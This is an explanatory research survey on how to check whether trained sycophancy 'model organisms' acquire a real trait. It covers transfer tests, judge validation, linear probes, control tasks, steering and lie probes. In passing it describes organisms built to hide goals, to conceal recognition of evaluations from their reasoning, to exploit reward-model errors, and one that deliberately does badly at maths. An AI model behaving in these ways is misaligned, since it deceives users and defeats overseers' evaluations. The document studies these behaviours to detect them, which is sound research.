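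Some of the failures were easy to see. The AuditBench model that defers to users has a base model that reasons in a marked block before answering. The base model used the block correctly every time, but the organism did so only 56% of the time and sometimes filled it with junk, such as stray Russian and Chinese words. Several AuditBench models also repeated their training material. They had learned their behaviours from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 responses from one group mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. When the team examined 300 of these responses, 41% had no connection to the prompt. When asked what had inspired a book's author, the flattery model credited PRISM-4's style of communication.

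Readers disputed how much this matters. One commenter thought preference coherence might reflect something real but called the rest of the evidence "quite weak". The commenter argued that worse prediction of web text isn't necessarily bad in a model trained for conversation, that the losses on MMLU were very small, and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow instructions less well. The commenter concluded that the problem matters when researchers use organisms to stress-test auditing methods, because overly obvious quirks make the test too easy, but not when they study extreme characters or emergent misalignment.

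An AuditBench developer added that the team had trained its models without reasoning and used a prompt format with no place for it. This probably explains the broken reasoning blocks. The main AuditBench results came from Llama models instead.

These replies explain several of the measurements, but not the leaked documents. Another group of researchers said they had found similar leakage in many public organisms outside AuditBench. The list of affected uses also looks too short, because it matters a great deal in a study of sycophancy whether a model defers to a user because it is inclined to or because it has lost track of the conversation.

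### Different training, same behaviour

Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they compared organisms that behaved the same way but were trained differently. They used 80 published versions of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about buying cars. Each version followed a hidden rule, such as approving only cars from 2010 or earlier. The organisms' chat quality was 85.7% of the base model's, and they scored 46.7% on the naturalness of their reasoning.

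The second figure doesn't mean that the reasoning was half as good. A judge model read solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and guessed whether the organism or the base model had written each one. The researchers converted its accuracy into a score:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), up to a maximum of 1

The organism scores 100% if the judge is right half the time, as it would be by guessing. A score of 46.7% means the judge was right about 77% of the time, so the reasoning had become recognisably different, though not necessarily worse. Versions with ordinary chat data mixed into their training were even easier to recognise, at 97% to 99% accuracy. On the researchers' own medical organisms, the judge seems to have relied on features such as bullet points that the models had picked up from the chat data.

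The loss of chat quality is better evidence of damage. It reached about 20% in organisms with the most complicated rules, while their MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 54.6%. Some organisms had also lost the ability to explain their decisions. One gave no explanation when asked, presumably because its training had consisted of single-word answers.

The researchers then retrained all 80 organisms with DPO. The new versions followed their rules at least 95% of the time, as the originals had, and recovered most of the lost quality. The judge could identify their reasoning only 53% to 58% of the time. So the damage came from the training method and wasn't an unavoidable result of the behaviour.

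GRPO, like DPO, trains a model by comparing answers, so these results might suggest that it would do little damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that GRPO could match supervised fine-tuning on a new task while keeping the model closer to the base model and causing less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller drops in performance on other tasks with GRPO, although distance from the base model predicted those drops only moderately well (a correlation of 0.52).

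But learning from comparisons doesn't guarantee that a model stays coherent. When Wang and colleagues removed a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, DPO at high learning rates left some of their medical organisms repeating one token or stopping after a few words. Coherence also depends on the reward. A reward for correct answers gives some protection because a model that becomes incoherent stops receiving it, whereas a phrase list still rewards an incoherent answer that contains the phrase. The collapsed reasoning in *DecepChain* and the ninefold drop in accuracy after training on answer tags both came from GRPO with rewards that didn't depend on most of the answer.

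In Sahoo's experiment, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, so a severe loss of knowledge is unlikely. But the Arcadia and Gemma results show that a model can keep its MMLU score while its conversation deteriorates, and conversation is where researchers would look for sycophancy.

### What a word count would show

A researcher could count how many answers contain an agreement word before and after training, using prompts like the training prompts. The count could rise in all of these cases, just as it would if the model had learned only the words or had become sycophantic.

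With a lower threshold, the count should rise both for users who are right and for users who are wrong. If the test includes only users who are wrong, the result looks the same as sycophancy. The count may also understate the change, because a model can endorse someone without using a word from Sahoo's agreement list. For example, "None of this was your fault" contains nothing from the list but could fully endorse someone who was at fault.

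A reward-seeker's count of sycophantic answers would depend on what the prompt suggests about grading. The count might be high on prompts that resemble training and low on a well-known sycophancy benchmark, if the model recognises the benchmark and predicts that it rewards honesty. A researcher might then conclude that the sycophancy was narrow or that training had failed, even though the model would agree with almost anyone if it expected agreement to score well.

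Damage to a model could raise or lower its count of agreement words. A model stuck repeating "yes" would get a perfect score, while one that produces junk might score below the base model. Leaked training text can also contain agreement words. When a prompt only proposed exploring "a nuanced perspective", one of the AuditBench models that Arcadia Alignment tested began its reply with "You're right" and went on to discuss PRISM-4. A word count would record this as agreement, although the user hadn't made a claim.

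## Testing whether the behaviour survives a change of words and setting

A behavioural transfer check changes the wording, the language or the task to test whether a model became sycophantic or learned only the rewarded words. These two kinds of model should behave differently after the change. The model organism passes if it still shows the behaviour more often than the base model does on the same prompts, with the same scoring.

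It makes sense to start with checks close to the training task and move outwards. Close checks are good at ruling the trait out. If an organism doesn't endorse false answers to the kind of trivia question it was trained on, there is little point in testing it on poetry. Endorsement far from training is better evidence for a trait, because a verbal habit alone is unlikely to produce it there, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one.

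### Reading the same answers for meaning

The smallest change is to keep the training task but score answers with a judge instead of a word count. Scoring the organism with the training word list is circular, because training selected answers for containing those words. The count will rise whenever the optimiser works, and it will repeat every error in the list. For example, if the reward counted "That is not true" as agreement, the evaluation will too.

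Suppose listed phrases appear in 15% of answers before training and 90% after, while a judge finds that the share of answers endorsing the user's false claim rises only from 12% to 14%. Measured by the word list alone, the model would seem to have changed greatly, but it endorses false claims about as often as before.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* used keywords only for measurement. The researchers told each model to begin its answer with "AGREE", "DISAGREE" or a partial version of either, and a program scored the opening words 1 for full agreement, 0 for full disagreement and 0.5 for either partial version. If the opening didn't match, the program searched the rest of the answer for keywords, and it dropped answers with no match. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, since the opening word is the answer. But "agree" is also on the list of words that Sahoo rewarded, so an organism trained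 on that list might write "AGREE" because that word was rewarded and then argue against the user.

The researchers write that they validated the program's labels against manual annotations. The appendix they cite contains the matching rules but no human labels or agreement rate, so the program's accuracy is unknown.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of its judge model against human labels. The researchers used the judge to find places where a model's written reasoning identified the situation as a test. One of them then labelled 50 pieces of reasoning by hand and agreed with the judge on 47. In the other three, the judge had flagged something that the researcher had not. The sample contained only 15 pieces that the judge hadn't flagged, which is too few to show that it rarely misses anything. For a sycophancy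 organism, the hand-labelled sample should include plenty of answers that open with "you're right" and then correct the user.

A pass at this stage shows only that the organism endorses false claims on its training task, and it can be a false positive if the judge reacts to the agreeable opening. A failure is strong evidence against sycophancy unless the judge misses implicit endorsements, such as an answer that builds on the user's error without pointing it out.

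### Taking out the trained words

Researchers can block the listed words while the model writes, or let it write freely and delete the words before scoring. Donnelly and colleagues used deletion when measuring their organism's general abilities. They had trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in nearly all of its answers to MMLU questions, where it could have caused scoring errors. They therefore scored each saved answer twice, once as written and once with only the § signs removed.

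With the signs removed, the organism scored 88.4% on MMLU, against 91.5% for the base model. It scored 81.6% against 85.9% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 83.5% against 90.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The symbol can't explain these modest losses.

The same precaution would suit a sycophancy organism, although words of agreement are harder to remove than a meaningless symbol. If a user claims that Australia's capital is Sydney, deleting "yes" from "Yes, it's Sydney" leaves an endorsement, while deleting "you're right" from "You're right, the capital is Canberra" leaves a correction. If the whole answer is "You're right", nothing remains. Researchers should count such answers separately, because treating them as non-endorsements would hide the behaviour of a model that says only "You're right".

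Deleting "you're right" from a response can give a different result from blocking the model from writing it. After deletion, the judge still reads text that the model wrote as a continuation of the phrase, and the phrase may have led the model to endorse the claim. Blocking shows what the model does without the phrase. An organism that passes with deletion but fails with blocking has probably learned to write a phrase that leads it to endorse claims, rather than a tendency to endorse them even without the phrase.

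### New phrasings and languages

Researchers can then change the prompt. If every training prompt had a user who was "pretty sure" and asked "Do you agree?", the test prompts can have users who mention a belief in passing, quote a teacher or never ask for agreement.

Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to resist pressure, then tested it on prompts that presented the pressure differently. The training prompts put a statement of authority before the question, presenting the user as a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate. The test prompts worked the pressure into a story, such as a question about whether the user's physics teacher is correct. On matters of opinion, the trained Llama 3.1 kept its stance more often than the original when the pressure came from an authority (95.4% compared with 92.1%) or a group consensus (94.1% compared with 90.8%). It did not improve when the pressure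 came from the user's emotional investment (93.1% compared with 93.4%). The 100 opinion prompts covered all three kinds of pressure, so each difference comes from a few prompts at most.

Rewording a prompt can easily change the kind of pressure it applies. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, while recasting the issue in moral terms consistently reduced it. An organism might therefore fail to show the behaviour on a reworded prompt because the new wording applies less pressure. Testing the base model on every wording shows how much pressure each one applies.

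A single word can also distort the results. In BBH, a set of reasoning tasks that Donnelly and colleagues used, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". This word alone predicted whether the organism would write § with an AUC of 0.973 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone who looked only at BBH could mistake a response to the prompt format for recognition of a test. Rewording helps only if the new prompts don't share an accidental cue like this.

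Testing the organism in another language moves further from the listed strings. If training used English phrases and the organism also endorses false claims in German, it has learned more than a sequence of English tokens. But it may only have learned to write "you're right" in any language, so a judge still has to check what follows "du hast recht". If the organism doesn't endorse false claims in German, the result is hard to interpret when the base model answers fewer of the questions correctly in German or follows the conversation less well.

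### Matched prompts and users who are right

To compare prompts with and without the trigger, Wang and colleagues define two rates. The trigger is the feature of a prompt that is supposed to produce the behaviour, and for an organism M:

r(M) = share of prompts with the trigger on which M shows the behaviour

r_c(M) = share of matched prompts without the trigger on which M shows the behaviour

A successful organism has a high r and a low r_c. One of the researchers' medical organisms was meant to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient was a woman. One version of the training taught it to do this, and it would have seemed successful judged by r alone. But it also sometimes gave the diagnosis when the patient wasn't a woman, which raised r_c above the accepted limit of 0.05.

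The researchers tested each organism on 50 matched prompts, so an r_c limit of 0.05 allows two errors. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An unbiased model can also have an r_c above zero. For the organism meant to give Asian patients low doses, the low dose was correct in about a third of the matched cases. An organism's r_c should therefore be compared with the base model's.

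Researchers studying sycophancy have to decide what triggers it. If the trigger is that the user's claim is false, the matched prompts contain users who are right, but a sycophantic model, a model that agrees with everyone and a model that knows the answers will all endorse those users. If the trigger is the user's opinion, the matched prompt suggests the same wrong answer without presenting it as anyone's belief: "One possible answer is Sydney. Do you agree?"

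The invented figures below show why a study needs both kinds of matched prompt. They give the share of suggested answers that each model endorses.

| Model | User is sure of a wrong answer (r) | Same wrong answer, no opinion (r_c) | User is sure of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 8% | 96% |
| Defers to users | 92% | 14% | 98% |
| Says yes to any suggestion | 92% | 89% | 98% |
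| Prefers wrong answers | 92% | 90% | 20% |

All three trained models have an r of 92%. For the model that says yes to any suggestion, the user's opinion adds 3 percentage points, about as much as before training (4 points). This model agrees unconditionally, so it would be a mistake to call it sycophantic. For the model that defers to users, the user's opinion adds 78 points. Prompts in which the user is right identify the third model, which prefers wrong answers. Training can plausibly produce such a model when it rewards agreement only with false claims.

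In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with users 100% of the time, whatever character it was playing. The test's template always asks for agreement with a stated opinion, so the result could reflect extreme deference or a habit of writing "AGREE".

Opinion questions have no right answer to use in a matched prompt, but a test can have two users take opposite sides. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of 11 models found that they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Mohsin and colleagues kept the user's opinion fixed and changed the evidence. In one example, the user asserts that a universal basic income would reduce poverty, and the prompt supplies either studies that support this or studies that count against the policy. A model that follows the evidence should agree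 in one case and disagree in the other, so a model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would fail.

### Backing down and biased feedback

A more general disposition should affect behaviours that the training never included. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classifies sycophantic answers by what the model aligns itself with, how it changes the answer to do so and how severe the consequences are. Researchers can use this classification to choose tests that differ from training in more than topic. Two common tests are asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and asking for feedback on a piece of writing with and without a sign that the user is attached to it.

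The "Are you sure?" test usually counts changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that this mixes up how far a challenge moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose that two models choose between a right and a wrong answer, and that a challenge lowers the log-odds of the right one by 1 in both:

- a model that starts at 95% falls to 87% and keeps its answer
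- a model that starts at 60% falls to 36% and changes it

The challenge had the same effect on both models, but only the less certain one counts as sycophantic. Training that made an organism less sure of its facts could therefore raise the number of changed answers without making it more deferential. Recording the probabilities before and after the challenge would show whether this had happened.

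Some models will also change an answer after any second message. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. The researchers wrote the assistant's earlier verdict on each moral dilemma themselves and ran the dilemma with both possible verdicts. The user then gave an opinion, issued a bare challenge or wrote a neutral filler line. Changes after the filler line serve as r_c. The study also cites related work in which models that had only been pretrained rarely gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge, whereas models with further training did. Backing down may therefore develop separately from deferring to an opinion in the prompt, and an organism that fails the "Are you sure?" test could still be sycophantic in the way its trainers intended.

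Mohsin and colleagues' SycophancyEval results are the best example of this kind of transfer, although they trained the models to reduce sycophancy. The table shows five models before and after that training. The feedback gap is how much more positive a model is about work the user owns.

| Model | Follows a suggested wrong answer | Changes its answer after "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap (points) |
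|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.5 → −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 |

The training lowered the rate of following a suggested wrong answer by 16 to 17 percentage points, and the rate of backing down by at most about 4. The second drop was small more because the models seldom backed down to begin with than because the training transferred poorly. In the four models that ever backed down, the rate fell by 61% to 74% of its original value, while the rate of following wrong answers fell by less than a quarter of its original value and stayed above 50%. With 200 questions per test, the drops in backing down also amount to only a few answers per model.

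Results on ELEPHANT, another benchmark, show a clearer limit. In their conclusion, Mohsin and colleagues report gains of 11 to 18 points on two forms of sycophancy, validating the user and being indirect. They report no improvement on two others, accepting the user's framing and siding with the user on moral questions. They explain that avoiding these last two requires a model to challenge the premise of a question, which their training didn't teach. The paper gives no table for these results, so it is hard to judge how firm they are.

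Training that suppresses agreement across several tests is at best indirect evidence that rewarding agreement would spread equally far. An organism can also pass a test of one behaviour and fail a test of another for legitimate reasons. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats excessive praise and agreement with false claims as distinct behaviours, and warns that a model which improves on one may keep the other. Failure on a standard benchmark is even weaker evidence that the behaviour did not transfer, since benchmarks did not detect the lowered threshold for agreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

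### Long conversations and tasks with tools

The tests that differ most from training put the organism in long conversations or have it use tools to carry out a task as an agent. For example, a programmer might insist that a bug is in a file that doesn't contain it, and the test measures whether the organism edits that file or points out the mistake.

Donnelly and colleagues' organism mostly did not carry the behaviour over to settings unlike its training prompts. When told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, the organism wrote § in 94.3% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With the same statement, it did so in only 6.3% of tasks in AgentHarm, which involve harmful work with tools, and in 0.4% of simulated office scenarios. The researchers attribute the low rates to the format, which differed a lot from the training prompts. That is probably part of the explanation,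 but the rate was also only 7.5% on a task without tools, in which the organism judged whether another AI's answer was safe.

A sycophancy organism could fail for the same reason, or because training damaged its ability to use tools. Checking that it can complete the task when the user is right would help distinguish these explanations from a lack of sycophancy.

A pass can also mislead, because an agent that edits the wrong file may just be following instructions. The test therefore needs a matched version in which the programmer asks for the same edit without claiming that the bug is there. Long tasks also offer more chances to show the behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues counted an AgentHarm task as positive if § appeared in any of the organism's turns. By that rule, a model with a 2% chance of wrongly agreeing in each turn would count as sycophantic in about a third of 20-turn conversations.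 Comparing the organism with the base model isn't enough if one tends to write more turns, so researchers should also report the rate per turn.

### When "trait" is the right word

No single check can establish when a behaviour has become a trait, and most model organisms will pass some checks and fail others. In the study of hidden objectives by Marks and colleagues, the model exploited reward-model errors that had been left out of its training, which is about as convincing as behavioural evidence gets.

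The § organism is a hard case, but it arguably has a disposition. Whether it wrote § depended on what the system prompt meant. When the prompt stated that the organism was not being evaluated, the rate of § fell below 1% on all 16 sets of test prompts, including MMLU, where it had been 99.7%. Without such a statement, the organism responded to only some signs of a test. It wrote § on 72.4% of the prompts that the base model had described as resembling test questions, and on 16.5% of the others. On prompts that the base model had described as possible attempts by the user to evaluate it, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. "Recognises exam-style questions as tests" therefore describes the organism better than "recognises evaluations". Many different questions bring out this disposition, although it is narrower than the one the researchers set out to create.

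The opposite hard case is a behaviour that spreads widely without being the trait. An organism might open with "good point" or "what a lovely idea" in every language, on every topic and in every kind of task. Asked about a weak poem, it praises the idea and then lists the faults accurately. When a user is wrong about a fact, it compliments the question and gives the right answer. This organism would pass any transfer check that scored its tone, and it might count as sycophantic under a loose definition that includes flattery. But the formula of Shapira and colleagues counts endorsement of false stances, and by that measure the organism is no more sycophantic than before.

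Changes in the content of the answers therefore matter more than how widely the style spreads. If an organism endorses false claims without the listed words, in new phrasings, and much more often when a user believes them, researchers can give it a limited description, such as "defers to users on factual questions". To call it sycophantic without qualification, they should also find a change in at least one behaviour that the reward could not have reinforced, such as abandoning correct answers or overpraising bad work. Even then, these behaviours may not all come from one disposition. *Gotta Catch them all* found that different kinds of pressure can produce the same sycophantic behaviour through different internal pathways, so an organism could pass several checks for unrelated reasons.

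## What probes and other internal measurements can show

Two organisms can produce the same answers in different ways, so some researchers also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The rival accounts of string-matching training predict different activations. If the organism learned only the words, its activations while it corrects a user should resemble the base model's, apart from whatever produces "you're right". If it acquired the trait, its activations should shift towards the pattern that appears when the base model gives in to a user who is wrong. If training lowered its threshold for agreeing, a general signal of agreement should be stronger whether the user is right or wrong.

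### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. Building a linear probe for sycophancy takes four steps:

1. Collect answers to users who are wrong, and have a judge label each one as endorsing the claim (1) or correcting it (0).
2. Run each conversation through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over the answer. Each answer becomes a list h of a few thousand numbers.
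3. Fit a logistic classifier to most of the examples. It learns a weight for each number (the list w) and a constant b, and the function σ turns the total into a probability: probability of endorsement = σ(w · h + b).
4. Score the remaining examples and compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a random endorsement scores higher than a random correction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

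The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space along which the score rises. Subtracting the average activation for corrections from the average for endorsements is another way to find a direction, and it requires no fitting.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a published deception probe of this kind at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The probe, trained on one dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.963 on another in which the model played roles. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. Such detection rates depend heavily on how researchers set the threshold. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the original probe's threshold code, and correcting it cut the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

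### When the probe finds only the listed words

The quickest way to get labelled examples from a string-matching organism is to label all its answers sycophantic and all the base model's answers non-sycophantic. Suppose "you're right" appears in 95% of the organism's answers and 5% of the base model's. A probe that detected only that phrase would rank 90.25% of pairs (one answer from each model) correctly and tie on 9.5%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.95, even if the organism had corrected every user.

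Probes for other properties have also responded to particular words rather than the property itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier on word counts instead of activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process", which contain alarming words. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all did much worse on unfamiliar data, so choosing a different layer may not help.

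Still, some probes detect more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for word-based classifiers.

The easiest way to check a probe is to compare it with a word-based classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained several such classifiers, using single words, word pairs, short character sequences and text length, and compared its probes with the best one. If a sycophancy probe can't beat such a baseline, it gives no evidence about the model beyond what is visible in the text.

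Researchers can also balance the vocabulary by including equal numbers of endorsements and corrections among the answers that contain a listed phrase, and again among those that don't. The presence of a phrase then doesn't predict whether an answer is an endorsement or a correction. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for much of its dataset of 163,016 conversations for training lie probes. An assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be a lie, depending on the first answer, so the word alone doesn't show whether the assistant is lying.

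Training the probe on the base model, or on sycophancy data from elsewhere, prevents it from learning a link that the reward created. But people who write "you're right" usually do agree, and the probe could learn that link from ordinary text, so the data still needs balancing. The organism's training may also have changed which direction represents sycophancy. If a probe from the base model finds nothing, researchers should check whether it still works by explicitly telling the organism to flatter the user and seeing whether the score rises.

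Another option is to read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the organism has written any listed words. These activations still carry information about what the model is likely to write next, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* notes, so a probe could pick up the organism's tendency to open with "you're right" before the phrase appears. Balancing the examples by what the organism goes on to write would deal with this.

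### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is:

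selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could memorise nearly all the random tags. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first but more selective, probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

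*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. The task gives a word the same tag every time, so the best strategy is memorisation, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control is more useful if it targets the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes only detected how far into a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One of its controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average for the two models.

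For a string-matching organism, the corresponding control would shuffle labels separately within the answers that contain a listed phrase and within those that don't. A probe that detects only the phrase does equally well on real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. In the earlier example, both scores would be about 0.95, and even a perfect probe could beat the control by only 0.05. The control therefore works best on data where the phrase alone doesn't predict most of the labels.

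### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise have separate directions. They wrote arithmetic and factual prompts in which the user's claim was right or wrong, kept only questions the model could answer correctly without the claim, and added varied praise to some answers. To stop the praise direction from reflecting particular words, they included phrases that sound like praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate".

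In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Those layers represented agreement, but not whether the user was right. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, although it rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer.

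A probe trained only on examples where the user is wrong may detect agreement in general, so its training data should also include examples where the user is right, as the behavioural tests do.

The sycophancy direction may still not be specific to deference. When a model endorses a false claim despite being able to give the correct answer, its output also contradicts what it has learned, and the direction could partly reflect that contradiction. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

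Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work. In Gemma 3 4B, the average similarity was slightly negative (−0.22). Pushing the model along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate but didn't stop it from backing down, so deference seems to be at least partly separate from truthfulness.

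The probes reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 of the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. But differences in vocabulary could explain much of this accuracy. In the printed example, the sycophantic answer opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and an apology, while the other opens with "I understand your doubt, but actually". A classifier that only counts how often each word appears could easily separate answers like these. The probes were accurate even in early layers, which also fits this explanation.

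### Steering and ablation

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may not use it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual response, which is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model writes, and ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

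steering: new h = h + αv

ablation: new h = h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1

Genadi and colleagues steered their models away from sycophancy in three places: the residual stream; the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately; and selected attention heads, which move information between tokens. As a control, they steered with random directions. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer after the user objected.

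| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, feed-forward blocks | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

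Only steering the attention heads clearly worked. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks reached 99.6% and 97.3% accuracy, but steering either one didn't lower the rate. In Llama, every intervention lowered the rate, including the random ones, so all three probe directions would have looked effective if compared only with the unsteered model.

In one steered answer that is especially relevant to phrase-trained organisms, Gemma still wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologised after the user objected, but then repeated its original, correct answer. Steering changed the content here but left the agreeable words in place, so the direction in those heads can't represent only the words.

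Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering could be quite specific. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while genuine agreement and praise each changed by no more than about 1 point on average. In later layers, removing one behaviour's directions from the activations made that behaviour undetectable but left the other two detectable.

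Researchers could find a sycophancy direction in the base model, using examples with balanced vocabulary, and then ablate it in the organism. If the organism keeps writing "you're right" but endorses fewer false claims, its endorsements depend on something the base model already used for sycophancy. If the phrase disappears and the endorsements remain, the direction mostly represented the phrase. Strong interventions can also make a model's output incoherent (Gemma and Llama sometimes repeated themselves or produced nonsense), so a drop in endorsements is evidence only if the answers still make sense.

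Steering works on ordinary models, so it doesn't show that training changed anything. To show that, researchers need to compare activations before and after training. In one small example, a Stanford student used GRPO to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less sycophantic, with a reward for correct answers minus a judge's score for deference. The student also tracked the model's position along a sycophancy direction, found by comparing answers written under instructions to flatter and instructions to be honest.

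In two training runs, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but the position along the direction moved slightly towards sycophancy, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The student then ran the trained model's answers through the base model and got almost the same shift (0.32 compared with 0.29), so the shift came from the text the trained model wrote rather than from a change in how it processed text. The project covered one model and 200 test questions, and the effects were small, but the check is easy to run and would suit string-matching organisms well. If an organism's answers get the same probe score when run through the base model, the probe is responding to what the organism wrote.

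The student also tried adding the direction to the reward. The model moved more than a standard deviation away from sycophancy along that direction, but the judge's score barely changed. Like other proxy rewards, a probe's score can improve in training without much change in the behavior it is meant to measure.

### Lie probes on organisms with hidden goals

Most attempts to probe model organisms have looked for lying, which overlaps with sycophancy when a model endorses a claim it knows is false. Cooney and colleagues argue that many organisms may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it believes otherwise, and it may instead have learned to repeat the sentence automatically. In seven families of published organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

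They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own on examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also checked some of the beliefs outside training. For example, an organism that secretly believes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates the user's diary into French. The user-gender organisms showed the intended belief in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

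Three detectors that didn't use the model's reasoning worked well when a prompt told the model to lie, with median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.) On the trained organisms, they scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A probe validated on prompted sycophancy could fail on a trained organism in the same way.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data and probes that can combine several layers and tokens. They tested seven of these organisms and a new one, asking each about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The median AUROC was 0.908. It was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

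The probes had little advantage over asking the model directly. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913.

In a stricter comparison, two organisms denied the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Vocabulary can't explain this result, but some unrelated difference between the two models might. However, the probe was trained on other kinds of falsehood, not on the difference between these organisms. The tests within a single organism rule out a difference between models, although their questions name different goals. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the probe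 detects something about the organism's own state. Researchers could use the same design by giving identical text to a phrase-trained organism and to a model with demonstrated sycophancy.

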